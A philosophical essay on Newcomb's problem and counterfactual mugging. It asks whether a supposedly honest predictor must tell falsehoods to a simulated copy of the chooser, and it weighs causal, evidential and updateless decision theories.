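# Whether Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging depend on deceiving a simulated copy

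## Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and the promise of an honest predictor

Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. Each involves a predictor, a being that forecasts what you will do and decides whether to pay you based on that forecast. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to other philosophers in a 1969 essay, and they have disagreed about it ever since. Counterfactual mugging appeared forty years later on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. It uses the same kind of predictor, but you learn about the game only after you have lost it.

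Many versions of Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging add that the predictor never lies. Some readers doubt that this is possible. If the predictor forecasts your choice by running a copy of you, and the copy has to hear the same announcement you hear, then part of the announcement seems false when made to the copy. Judging whether this undermines the puzzles requires knowing them in some detail.

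### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist, devised the problem. Nozick restated it in reply to readers of *Scientific American*, and Gardner (1974) printed the reply in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, one of his columns for the magazine. Box 1 contains $1,000. Box 2 contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only Box 2. Before you choose, a predictor forecasts your choice. If it expects you to take only Box 2, it puts the million there; if it expects you to take both, it leaves Box 2 empty. You know all this, and the predictor's record with you and with other people who faced the same boxes gives you enormous confidence in it. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008), like many later accounts, makes Box 1 transparent, which makes no difference to the arguments.

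| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take only Box 2 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the predictor has already put the million in Box 2 or left it out. Taking both gets you $1,000 more either way. You get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Decision theorists say that an act *dominates* its rival when it does better in every possible state of the world, and it seems mad to pick the dominated one. One of Gardner's correspondents, a physicist, tried to avoid this conclusion by comparing Box 2 to an electron that hasn't definitely gone through either of two slits until someone looks. Nozick answered by supposing that the far side of the box is transparent and that somebody has been looking into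 it for a week. That person knows whether the money is there, yet your decision hardly seems to have changed.

The argument for one box starts from the predictor's record. Write R for the probability that the forecast is right, and let it be the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the expected winnings for each act:

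V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

If the predictor is right nine times in ten, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. If R is the predictor's accuracy, taking one box is better on average whenever 2,000,000 × R exceeds 1,001,000. This means R only has to be above 0.5005, barely better than a coin flip. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the guaranteed prize. If it were only ten times as large, R would have to exceed 0.55.

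*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) states the two general rules behind these arguments. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act *a* with the highest E(U | A = *a*), the expected value given that you perform it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the highest E(U(*a*)), the expected value if an outside intervention set your act to *a* without changing anything that your act does not cause. EDT gives the two formulas above for the boxes. For CDT, let *q* be your probability that the million is already in Box 2. Nothing you do now can change what is in the box, so taking only Box 2 is worth *q* × 1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Neither value depends on the predictor's accuracy R. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT recommends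 taking both boxes even if the predictor is certain to be right, because the one-boxer is sure of the million but would still have done better by taking both.

In Gardner's column, Nozick uses a case about heredity to explain why someone might disregard evidence as good as the predictor's record. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of a painful disease and would have passed on the gene for it, along with a bent for scholarship. T had neither. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to playing baseball, but he reasons that becoming an academic would make it likely that S is his father, so he picks baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice of career changes what the man should believe about his father but does not change his genes. Defenders of CDT think that the one-boxer makes the same mistake. But Nozick granted that a clear case does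 not settle an unclear one merely by resembling it, since whatever makes the second case hard might also be a reason to decide it differently.

One-boxers reply, as Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* puts it, that people who take only the second box tend to walk away rich. Causal decision theorists accept this but deny that it matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they regard the problem as an unusual one that rewards irrationality. They can agree that a sensible person who expected to face the problem would train himself to be a one-boxer, and still hold that the act itself is irrational. *Decision Theories* (2012), a primer on LessWrong, defends the problem against the charge of unfairness on the ground that the payout depends only on which act the predictor foresees, not on the reasoning behind it. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with a solution,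 89 would take one box and 37 would take both (the rest proposed to cheat or rejected the problem), and Sjölander still finds no consensus among specialists.

The idea of training oneself in advance suggests judging a choice by the policy behind it. A *policy* is a plan for what to do in response to each thing you might be told or see. To judge a policy *ex ante* is to judge it from before you learn which situation you are in. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) say in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that the ex ante best policy in Newcomb's problem is to take one box, but they add a caveat. If the predictor works from your DNA at birth, a causal reasoner who asks at any later time which policy to commit to will still choose two boxes, because a commitment made then cannot affect the DNA. Taking one box is therefore the best policy ex ante only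 if you treat the policy as evidence about the forecast, or judge it from a time early enough for the policy to cause the forecast. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that was best ex ante, whatever it has since learned, so under either of those conditions it takes one box.

### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, you can't see what is in Box 2. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) introduces a case in which you already know the outcome, and it is bad for you. Omega, the usual name for the predictor on LessWrong, says that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and that it had decided to ask you for $100 in that case. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega can work out what you would do on tails even when the coin lands heads.

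Look at this from before the toss. Someone whose policy is to pay can expect

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and someone whose policy is to refuse can expect $0. Now look at it from where you stand. The coin has landed. If you pay, you are $100 poorer; if you refuse, you keep your money. Nesov adds that nothing else in reality will happen differently as a result of what you do, so there is no later kindness from Omega to hope for.

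His Omega makes no mistakes, but paying can have the higher expected value even if Omega is sometimes wrong. Suppose Omega is right with probability R about both payers and refusers. Before the coin toss, paying is worth 0.5 × R × 10,000 − 50, and refusing is worth 0.5 × (1 − R) × 10,000, since Omega sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. Paying is worth more when R is above 0.505, so a poor predictor is enough, as in Newcomb's problem.

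Nesov sets up counterfactual mugging to rule out several easy reasons for paying. You learn of the game and the coin toss at the same time, so you can't have signed a contract with a third party to lose $1,000 if you refuse Omega, which would have made paying the obvious choice. The deal is unique and you will never see Omega again, so you can't pay in the hope of profiting next time. The coin is deterministic, so on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics it lands the same way in almost all branches, and you have little reason to pay for the sake of versions of you who saw heads. Such details affect people's intuitions. The LessWrong wiki's entry on the puzzle reports an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that most people agree to pay if Omega is a regular feature of the world and often makes such offers.

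According to the same entry, a CDT agent refuses to pay, since paying causes nothing except the loss of $100. An EDT agent also refuses, although it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. There, it does not know what Box 2 contains, and its choice is evidence about the contents. Here, it already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying has an expected value of −$100 and is not evidence of a better outcome. An updateless agent pays, because paying was the best policy before the toss and it does not change its plan on learning the result. The EDT agent therefore chooses as the updateless agent does in Newcomb's problem, but as the CDT agent does in counterfactual mugging.

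"Updateless" describes when an agent settles its plan, and it can apply to more than one theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses an updateless variant of CDT, and *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) contrasts an "updateful" causal agent, which makes whatever choice seems best at the time, with an updateless one, which treats its choices as a single decision problem. Newcomb's problem requires considering what would happen if you acted differently. Counterfactual mugging also requires considering what the world would be like if you had observed something else, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls an *observation counterfactual*.

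A commenter under Nesov's post argues for paying by imagining that Omega says it would have given you $10,000, except that it simulated asking you for $100 and you refused. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and to be that sort of person, you had better pay when asked. Another commenter objects that this is not the situation, because the toss is over and you lost. The figure of $4,950 is also an average over two outcomes, one of which you know did not happen. The two sides disagree about whether that outcome should still count, so the average alone cannot settle the question. Those who favor paying have to explain why a judgment made before the toss should still decide what you do after it. Those who favor refusing have to explain why they would gladly have signed a contract to pay an hour earlier but now want to break it. The LessWrong entry notes that nearly everybody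 would precommit if they could.

The two puzzles differ in a way that bears on how obliged a one-boxer should feel to pay Omega. In Newcomb's problem, someone who follows the best ex ante policy usually collects the million himself. In the mugging, someone who follows it after tails pays so that a merely possible version of himself would have collected. The entry calls this a "mixed-upside" case, and someone could reasonably take one box in Newcomb's problem but refuse to pay in the mugging.

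### What the honesty of the predictor is for

Some commenters on Nesov's post questioned whether you would have good reason to believe Omega. One posted as Omega, announcing that the coin had come up tails and asking every reader for $100. Someone replied that he had forgotten to give them sufficient reason to believe him. Another commenter worried that a person who seems to meet Omega is more likely to have gone insane. A third invented No-mega, an equally trustworthy being who pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you might meet either being, the best policy depends on how likely you are to meet each. One reader calculated that, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 1, paying is better only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below 9/29.

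These are all ways of doubting the description of the problem, and we can rule them out by stipulation. Nesov says that Omega is "absolutely honest and trustworthy, no word-twisting", and adds that the facts are therefore as Omega says, so it did toss a coin and really would have given you $10,000. The chooser can take the description as known. If you could suspect a trick, you could refuse to pay simply because you don't give $100 to strangers on the strength of a story, and nobody could learn anything about decision theory from your refusal.

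Nozick got the same result without an honest speaker. In his 1974 version, as Gardner prints it, the predictor announces nothing, and Nozick tells the reader, "You know these facts, he knows you know them". Neal explicitly requires people who face the boxes to believe that they know everything about the setup except the forecast, on evidence strong enough that they ignore the possibility of being wrong. Later versions tend to have a character explain the setup. In *Decision Theories* a "very smart and honest alien" explains the boxes to the person who has to choose, and *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, which retells the mugging with stakes of $1 and $10, also has an honest predictor describe the deal. In these versions, the person choosing has to rely on the predictor's honesty for the knowledge that Nozick stipulated.

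Counterfactual mugging depends more on the predictor's honesty than Newcomb's problem does. In Newcomb's problem, you have a long record of correct predictions to go on, and you can open Box 2 afterwards. In the mugging, Omega might let you inspect the coin, but the crucial claim is about what Omega would have done on heads. If the coin lands tails, no observation can confirm that claim, so you have to rely on Omega's word. Nesov's phrase "no word-twisting" also matters, because it rules out statements that are literally true but framed to mislead.

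Accounts differ on how the predictor makes its forecast. Nozick suggested that the predictor could be God, or a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain to test a theory of terrestrial psychology. Nesov says only that Omega can compute what you would have done. The predictor in the $1 version has your source code and queries it. The promise of honesty covers what the predictor tells you, and Nesov does not discuss what it might tell a model of you while making its forecast.

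### The force of the puzzle

It would be easy to make either puzzle honest by turning it into a different and easier one. Suppose Omega came to you before the toss and offered the gamble openly. It could tell the plain truth throughout, and nearly everyone would accept, since $10,000 against $100 on a fair coin is a splendid bet. So a reworded version has to keep the *force of the puzzle*, meaning what made the original hard. Three tests check for it:

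1. *Disagreement.* The decision theories still disagree about what to do.
2. *The discouraging fact.* The chooser still knows the fact that makes one-boxing or paying look pointless. With the boxes, this is that the predictor has already filled Box 2 or left it empty. In the mugging, it is that the coin came up tails.
3. *Reliability.* The prediction is still as reliable as before.

The disagreement test follows common practice. Neal calls a case a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT conflict in it, and he cites other philosophers who do the same. In a game-show version that he criticises, the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty. Taking both boxes is then the right choice under both EDT and CDT, so the conflict disappears even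 though the boxes and prizes remain. Counterfactual mugging requires a different test, which is whether the updateless agent's choice conflicts with both CDT and EDT.

Some of Gardner's correspondents inadvertently showed how much Newcomb's problem depends on the forecast already being finished. They said that if the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try to settle on one box so that it could detect this. If the forecast came first, they would take both. Neal therefore gives his participants ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because any earlier deliberation might causally influence the forecast. Someone who cannot tell whether the forecast is still to come has a causal reason to take one box, and can do so without giving up causal decision theory. Proponents of the rival theories might still disagree about such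 a version, but over a new question, perhaps how likely it is that the forecast is finished.

A rewording that makes the predictor much less accurate can matter even if its accuracy stays above the thresholds of 0.5005 and 0.505 and the ex ante sums still favour the same choice. Neal quotes Nozick as presuming that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, and as calling it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right. Neal himself thinks that many people would take one box even at 0.6, and he notes that other philosophers happily work with 0.9. But he also points out that if the predictor is right about 90 per cent of people, you can tell yourself that you are among the tenth it gets wrong, which is much harder to believe at 99.99 per cent. A less accurate predictor therefore makes it easier to believe that you are an exception, which is why the test compares the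 reworded predictor with the original and ignores the threshold.

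## Where a false statement enters when the predictor runs a copy

Omega could forecast your choice by building a *simulated copy*, a running model of you, presenting the problem to it and observing what it does. The LessWrong post *Omega lies* argues that a predictor who works this way cannot be honest with everyone, and that "the completely trustworthy Omega lies to a greater or lesser extent" in both Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging.

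### The forecast step by step

In Newcomb's problem, Omega would do the following:

1. It scans you and records everything about you that might affect your choice.
2. It starts the copy in a simulated room with two simulated boxes.
3. It explains the problem to the copy, including the sentence "I have already made my prediction."
4. It observes whether the copy takes one box or both.
5. It puts the million in the real Box 2 or leaves it out.
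6. It gives the same explanation to the *real chooser*, the person outside the simulation whose money is at stake.

The statement "I have already made my prediction" is true at step 6 but false at step 3, when Omega has no prediction yet and is talking to the copy to get one. Changing the order of the steps would not help, because if Omega made its prediction before starting the copy, the prediction would have to come from somewhere else and the copy would be unnecessary.

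In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses the coin first. If it lands tails, Omega needs no forecast, because it pays out $10,000 only on heads. It truthfully tells you that the coin came up tails and asks for $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega has to find out what you would have done on tails. So it scans you, runs a copy and tells the copy that the coin came up tails, which is false. If the copy agrees to pay, Omega gives you $10,000.

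Omega could make some of these statements true by running a copy after every toss. About half of the copies would then be told correctly how the coin landed. But the copies run after heads, whose choices matter, would still be told something false. If Omega ran the copy before the toss, even "I have just tossed a coin" would be false.

The same check applies to the other things the chooser is supposed to know. In the table, Omega runs the copy in the mugging after the real coin has landed heads.

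| Sentence | For the copy | For the real chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: "I have already made my prediction" | False | True |
| Newcomb: "Nothing you do now can change what is in Box 2" | False of the real Box 2 | True |
| Newcomb: "You may keep what you take" | False, unless simulated money counts | True |
| Mugging: "I tossed a fair coin" | True | True |
| Mugging: "It came up tails" | False | True |
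| Mugging: "On heads, I pay you if you would have paid me on tails" | True of the person Omega scanned | True |
| Mugging: "Nothing else in reality will change because of what you do" | False | True |

The statement in the last row comes from the setup of *Counterfactual Mugging*. It is badly wrong when made to the copy, because somebody receives $10,000 if the copy hands over the simulated money.

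Every falsehood in the table, except the sentence about keeping the money, is a version of the discouraging fact. That fact is, in effect, that your choice comes too late to affect the forecast or what follows from it. This is false for the copy, because Omega runs the copy to make the forecast, so the copy's choice affects both.

The sentence about keeping the money is easier to make true. A commenter under *Omega lies* asks why Omega shouldn't pay the copy in simulated dollars, which are "fairly cheap when you're running the simulation". He grants that Omega might still be lying by omission if it doesn't mention that the simulation will end, but adds that Omega need not end it. Paying the copy could change what the copy has reason to want, but the prediction would still be unfinished.

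### What the argument claims

The argument of *Omega lies* has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If Omega simulates you, it tells the simulated you something untrue: that it has already decided, or (after heads) that the coin came up tails.
2. The arguments about the two puzzles work only because the simulated you accepts the untruth.
3. So Omega lies, and the puzzles depend on the lie.

The author applies a weaker version of the claim to predictors that run no copy. Such a predictor isn't lying to you "per se", but it is estimating how you would react to false information that you believed because it came from Omega. He concedes that the point "doesn't really change much to the arguments here" but calls it worth bearing in mind. One reader offered him £10 for each time doing so proved useful. Another called the argument verbal nitpicking, since neither puzzle requires Omega to simulate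 anyone.

The first premise follows from the steps above, at least if the copy's words refer to the same things as yours. The second is partly right. Suppose that when Omega says "tails", you think you might be in a simulation and the real coin might have landed heads, and you pay for that reason. Your copy is just as suspicious, so it pays too, and Omega's forecast is correct. The forecast only requires the copy to react as you would, whatever it believes.

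Counterfactual mugging is a hard choice only if you believe that the coin landed tails and that paying just loses you $100. If you think the coin might have landed heads, you have a reason to pay, and the choice is much easier. But if Omega's word makes you certain of tails, it must make your copy equally certain, and the copy will be wrong whenever the coin landed heads.

The author therefore concedes a little too much. He is right that the expected values don't change, but Omega's announcement is weaker evidence than it seemed. You hear "tails" if the coin lands tails, and a copy with your memories and way of thinking hears "tails" if it lands heads. Since someone in your state of mind hears "tails" either way, hearing it is evidence for tails only if you already know that you are the real chooser.

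### Why the copy must hear the same words

Omega could try to be honest by giving the copy a different announcement. Your way of deciding can be described as a function *c*, where *c*(*x*) is what you choose when *x* is everything you hear and see before choosing. Omega wants to know *c*(*x*) for the input that you, the real chooser, will receive. If it gives the copy a different input *y*, it learns *c*(*y*) instead, and it will be wrong about anyone for whom the two differ. A predictor that has to be right about every possible chooser must therefore give the copy the same input as the real chooser.

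The real chooser and the copy receive the same input, so both hear the same announcement. If a sentence in it is true in the real chooser's situation but false in the copy's, the copy hears a falsehood, regardless of Omega's character or how cleverly it chooses its words.

An honest Omega would mispredict those of Gardner's correspondents who would take one box only if the prediction had not yet been made. Suppose Omega truthfully tells the copy of such a person, "I have not yet made my prediction," and the copy takes one box. Omega then puts the million in Box 2 and truthfully tells the real person, "I have made my prediction." He takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. The change of wording makes no difference for someone who would take one box in either case. But Omega would have to know in advance which kind of person it was dealing with, and to know that, it must already have predicted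 how he would respond to each announcement.

In counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands heads and Omega truthfully tells the copy so, Omega has no reason to ask it for $100. Omega could instead ask whether the copy *would* have paid on tails, but the answer would only show what the copy believes about itself, which might not match what it would do if Omega actually asked for the money. Many people would sincerely answer yes and then find that they wanted to keep their $100.

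The following claims therefore can't all be true:

- Omega never says anything false to anyone who hears it.
- Omega makes its forecast by running a faithful copy, which hears the same announcement as the real chooser.
- The announcement contains a sentence that is true for the real chooser and false for the copy.

*Omega lies* gives up the first claim. Someone who wants to keep that claim can have Omega predict without running a copy, or can look for an announcement that is true for every hearer, such as "You are either the copy or the real chooser."

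A simpler solution is to limit the promise of honesty to real people and let Omega say whatever it likes to its simulations. Descriptions of Omega usually state the promise without exceptions. Another LessWrong post, *my fundamental question about omega*, describes Omega as a perfect predictor that is not malevolent, and adds, "And it doesn't lie." With the exception for simulations, the description would be consistent, and the real chooser would never hear anything false. But he could rely on the promise only if he knew that it covered him, and he can't learn this from Omega's announcement, because his copy hears it too.

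### "You are not the simulation"

Suppose a chooser asks Omega whether he is the copy, and Omega answers, "No, you are the real one. I finished the simulation an hour ago."

If Omega tells the copy as well as the real chooser that he is real, it tells the copy something false. The assurance also gives the real chooser no evidence that he is real, since he would hear it either way. If Omega assures only the real chooser, the assurance is true and informative, but the forecast now comes from a copy that did not receive it. Someone can exploit this difference with a policy of taking one box unless Omega assures him that he is real. His copy takes one box, so Omega fills Box 2. Omega then gives him the assurance, and he takes both boxes and collects $1,001,000.

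Omega therefore can't do all of the following: be honest with every hearer, reassure the real chooser, and remain reliable about people like this. The same is true if the reassurance is a password or a wrist stamp that only the real chooser receives, because that is also part of his input and his choice might depend on it. The copy has to see, as well as hear, the same things as the real chooser, although showing it a false scene raises problems of its own.

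Omega could also refuse to answer, and refuse the copy in the same way. This would be honest and wouldn't make the forecast less accurate, but it would leave whoever asked as unsure as before.

### A different coin

One commenter under *Omega lies* denies that Omega tells the copy anything false. He says the simulated coin did come up tails in the simulated world, and Omega is "simply talking about a different coin". He also asks why we should accept the copy as a real person who can be lied to, but not accept the world around it as that person's real world.

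A respectable theory of meaning supports this reply. In *Brains in a vat*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagines people who have never seen a tree and who find a picture of one. The picture represents a tree to us, but to them it represents only some strange object. The same is true of the mental image one of them forms from it, even if that image is exactly like yours. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states the principle as a causal constraint, that a term refers to an object only if the two have an appropriate causal connection. A brain that has always lived in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experience, has no such connection to real trees. On this view, its word "tree" does not refer to them, so it isn't making a mistake about them when it says that there is a tree ahead. David Chalmers has defended a related view, that someone who has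 always lived in a simulation has mostly true beliefs about the things around him, which are made of computation. If this is right, "the coin came up tails" could be true when the copy says it.

But Putnam's argument concerns a brain that has always been in a vat, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* explains that no evil neuroscientist or renegade machine put it there. Omega, in contrast, made the copy a moment ago by scanning somebody who has handled real coins all his life, so the copy's word "coin" has a causal history that includes real coins. Putnam considers a similar connection in his example of a mental image formed from a picture of a tree. Someone might argue that the image represents a tree because a causal chain runs from real trees through the picture to the image. Putnam responds by changing the example to remove the chain. In the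 version that the encyclopedia retells, the image comes from a blob of paint that resembles a tree by accident. Nobody can remove the chain in Omega's case, because the scan is itself the causal chain from real coins to the copy.

This does not prove that the copy is talking about the real coin, because the causal constraint is only a necessary condition for reference. A person who woke up in a simulation might start to use old words for new things after living there long enough, but the copy lives just long enough to hear an offer and respond. The coin in the offer is the one that decides whether Omega pays out $10,000, and only the real coin, which landed heads, does that.

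The copy could be a person even if no coin was tossed, which answers the commenter's challenge. A trainee pilot in a flight simulator is a real person, but he has not landed a plane. Similarly, whether the copy is a person depends on what happens inside the copy, which Omega reproduces in detail, while whether there was a coin toss depends on what happened outside it. Omega may have set the simulated coin to tails because that is the case it wants to know about. If so, the simulated coin shows tails in every such run, and reading "the coin" as the simulated one makes "it came up tails" true but "it was fair" false.

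Omega could fix this by simulating a fair toss and discarding the runs that come up heads. The announcement would then be entirely true of the simulated coin, but it would be seriously misleading. The copy would take it to mean that the $10,000 is lost, and could not know that Omega means a coin that decides nothing outside the simulation. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* rules out word-twisting by Omega as well as lying, and this would be a clear case of word-twisting.

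### Could "already decided" be true inside the simulation?

The commenter's reply concerns the coin. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding reply is that "I" and "my prediction" refer to a simulated Omega and its simulated prediction. This is harder to arrange because Omega would have to simulate the whole situation, including itself.

In the mugging, the program tosses a coin. On tails, it asks for $100. On heads, it simulates the tails case and observes what the copy does. The simulated Omega has no forecast to make, so it asks for the money, the copy answers, and the program stops. Everything the simulated Omega says can be true in its own world, including that it would have run a simulation if its coin had landed heads.

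In Newcomb's problem, the program must make its prediction before it speaks. To do so, it simulates a situation in which Omega has already made a prediction. If that prediction must also come from running a copy, the simulated Omega needs its own simulation, which contains another Omega that has already made a prediction, and so on without end. A program that finishes must stop at some level, and the copy at that level hears "I have already made my prediction" from an Omega that has not run a copy.

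Omega might avoid the regress by setting the simulated prediction by hand, just as it might set the simulated coin to tails. It would start the simulation with the million already in the simulated Box 2 and the prediction "one box" already in the simulated Omega's memory. The statement "I have already made my prediction" is then arguably true. But unlike the coin's face, the prediction has to match what the copy chooses. If the copy takes both boxes, the supposedly reliable predictor was wrong. Omega can't set the right prediction in advance without already knowing what the copy will do.

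Omega could run the copy twice, once with the simulated box full and a note saying "one box", and once with it empty and a note saying "both". The copy can't see into the box or read the note, so it makes the same choice both times, and the note matches that choice in only one run. In the other run, Omega has told the copy that its predictions are practically never wrong, but this prediction is wrong by design. The false part of what the copy is told is now "reliably" instead of "already". Even in the run where the note matches, the copy's choice still determines what Omega puts in the *real* Box 2, so the copy would be mistaken to think that its choice no longer makes a difference.

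Another defence treats the simulated announcement as a rehearsal, which is convincing as long as the rehearsal takes place in Omega's own thoughts and nobody is listening. If you plan to say "today is Thursday" tomorrow, and you run through the sentence in your head this evening, you haven't said anything false on a Wednesday. Omega might likewise be working out what will happen when it later says, "I have already made my prediction." But a faithful copy of you takes the sentence as addressed to it now and acts on it, so Omega's plan to say the sentence later is a weak excuse for misleading the copy.

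### Whether the false statement is a lie

A false statement isn't always a lie, so the title of *Omega lies* needs a further argument. Philosophers don't agree on a definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted definition is that you lie when you make a statement you don't believe, intending someone else to believe it. An older edition of that entry divides a close variant into four conditions: you make a statement, you believe it is false, you make it to another person, and you intend that person to believe it.

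After heads, Omega meets the condition about its own belief, because it knows that the coin did not land tails. It might try to avoid this by tossing the coin, leaving it covered and telling the copy "tails" without looking. This would not be a lie on the four-part definition, since Omega wouldn't believe that the statement is false. It would be a lie on the more widely accepted definition, which requires only that the speaker not believe what he says. That definition doesn't require the statement to be false, so Omega would be lying even if the coin had landed tails.

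The condition about intention is less clear. Pepp, in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think is False*, quotes a similar analysis from the philosopher Don Fallis, on which the liar intends the hearer to believe the statement *because* the liar has said it. This fits the puzzles well, since *Omega lies* stresses that you would believe the sentence because it comes from Omega. But Omega may not intend the copy to believe it. Omega wants the copy to react as you would, even if that means doubting the statement. It could therefore say that it foresees the copy's false belief but does not intend it.

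This defence is weak when the puzzle stipulates that the chooser believes what Omega says. Omega then gets a copy to believe "tails" in order to find out what you do when you believe it. The belief is a means to the forecast, and people normally intend the means they use. *Lying and Deception* also reports that several philosophers have argued that a lie doesn't require an intention to deceive, and on their accounts the defence fails entirely.

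If the coin lands heads, only the copy hears Omega say that it came up tails, so Omega must be addressing the copy. It would therefore be no better to say that Omega is addressing you and the copy merely overhears.

Omega can avoid lying in the strict sense by saying nothing, like the predictor in Nozick's version. A copy of a chooser who already knows the rules must believe them too, including that the predictor has finished. Omega could scan you after you have learned the rules, so that the copy gets this false belief with the rest of your memories. Nobody has made a statement to the copy, so on the definitions above nobody has lied to it. But the copy is as wrong about its situation as before, and Omega has deliberately made it so. This would be consistent with a promise never to lie, but might break a promise never to deceive anyone.

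The remaining condition is that the hearer must be another person. If the copy is a complete working model of your mind, with your memories and habits of reasoning, many people would find it hard to say that you are a person but the copy is not. But Omega only wants to know whether you take one box or two, and a much simpler model that calculates your answer without experiencing anything might be enough for that.

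Whether Omega can deceive a computation like that depends on what a belief is. If belief requires experience, the thin model believes nothing and cannot be deceived. If a belief is any internal state that guides choice in the way that your beliefs guide yours, the model falsely believes that the coin landed tails. A commenter under *Omega lies* says that to learn what a decision theory recommends, Omega must do "the functional equivalent of lying" to it, by following the theory down a branch that starts from an untrue statement by Omega. He leaves open whether the simulation is detailed enough to be consciously aware of the lie, which he considers a different question.

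A more neutral word for this is *spoofing*: feeding an agent, or a model of it, false inputs or false results of its own calculations. If you enter a position that isn't on the board into a chess program, it will recommend a move for that position, but nobody would say you had lied to it. If Omega's model of you is no more conscious than the chess program, Omega can spoof it and keep its promise never to lie. Omega still has to enter "tails" after the coin has landed heads, because it pays you the $10,000 only if the model responds to "tails" by paying.

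## Predicting without a simulated hearer

Omega might keep its promise of honesty by predicting your choice without building a copy of you or any other model that has to receive an announcement. *Omega lies* makes the fallback claim that even then, Omega is estimating how you would react to false information.

### Estimating a reaction to something untrue

One commenter answers that "estimating hypothetical situations is hardly a lie". He is right, because a lie requires a statement and somebody to receive it. Suppose you think of telling a friend, as a joke, that the airline has cancelled her flight, but you say nothing because you realise she would panic. You have predicted her reaction to a falsehood without lying to her. Omega does much the same if the coin lands heads and it predicts, without running a copy of you, that you would have paid on tails.

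The information may not even be untrue. In Newcomb's problem, the defence that Omega is only rehearsing a later announcement now succeeds, because no copy is listening to the rehearsal. In counterfactual mugging, Omega wants to know what you would do if the coin landed tails and Omega told you so, and in that case the statement would be true. Another commenter makes the point by asking whether your belief that the sky is green would be true in a world where it is green.

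The deal depends only on what you would do if the coin landed tails, so Omega never has to consider a case in which it lies. You could instead describe Omega as considering a case in which the coin lands heads and it tells you "tails". You would behave the same way in that case, because you couldn't tell the difference, and this may be why the fallback claim sounds plausible.

It is harder to say whether Omega can predict you well without a copy, and whether its method would require deceiving somebody else.

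### Proof, regularities and measurement

If the chooser is a computer program, Omega might be able to prove what it will do. For example, a program might read the announcement, count prime numbers for a year, multiply the total by zero, and take one box if the answer is zero. Anyone who reads the code can see that the program will take one box, without counting any primes or giving it an announcement to read.

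A predictor can also predict a program that really makes a decision without simulating it. Suppose a program estimates the predictor's accuracy R, applies the EDT formulas and picks the act with the higher value. We can prove that it takes one box whenever its estimate is above 0.5005. For the mugging, Omega would need to prove something like "if the input is 'tails', the output is 'pay'", which remains true of the program after the coin lands heads. To prove this, Omega supposes that the input is "tails" without asserting it to anybody, much as a mathematician supposes that a number is even.

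Omega could also rely on a regularity. A commenter under *Omega lies* imagines that humans, for some reason, always take one box, so Omega would only have to know that you are human. Another suggests that in a deterministic universe, Omega might exploit regularities in physics that have little to do with the rest of your thinking.

A predictor might instead measure your brain. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, argues that a measurement taken well before the decision is not good enough, because you might still decide differently. He proposes using scalp electrodes to detect brain activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding. A computer would use this signal to put the million in the box or leave the box empty.

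Predicting just before the choice requires no copy, but the real chooser is then told falsely that the prediction has already been made, when the computer won't make it until they have finished thinking. If you know this, you have a causal reason to settle on one box, like Gardner's correspondents who hoped the predictor would detect their resolve. Neal calls an interval of less than half a second between prediction and choice "ridiculous", since he wants choosers to have ample time to think.

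### Whether a perfect prediction amounts to running the person

Commenters on *Omega lies* disagreed about whether Omega could predict you without running a copy of you. One argued that anyone who predicts you perfectly must execute your "source code" on some kind of hardware, even if only in their mind. He compared this to uploading a brain, where we would expect the hardware to change and wouldn't mind if the output stayed the same. If he is right, every perfect predictor runs a copy, even if its method doesn't look like simulation.

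Another commenter posted a short function and said that many programmers could predict its output without running it or tracing it step by step. The first commenter replied that the function reduces to an instruction to return 42, so a programmer who sees this has simulated the parts that matter, in compressed form. But if this counts as simulating a program, the programmer did it while skipping almost everything the function does. Omega could likewise simulate you in this sense without anything in the process hearing or believing an announcement, so this kind of simulation doesn't make Omega dishonest.

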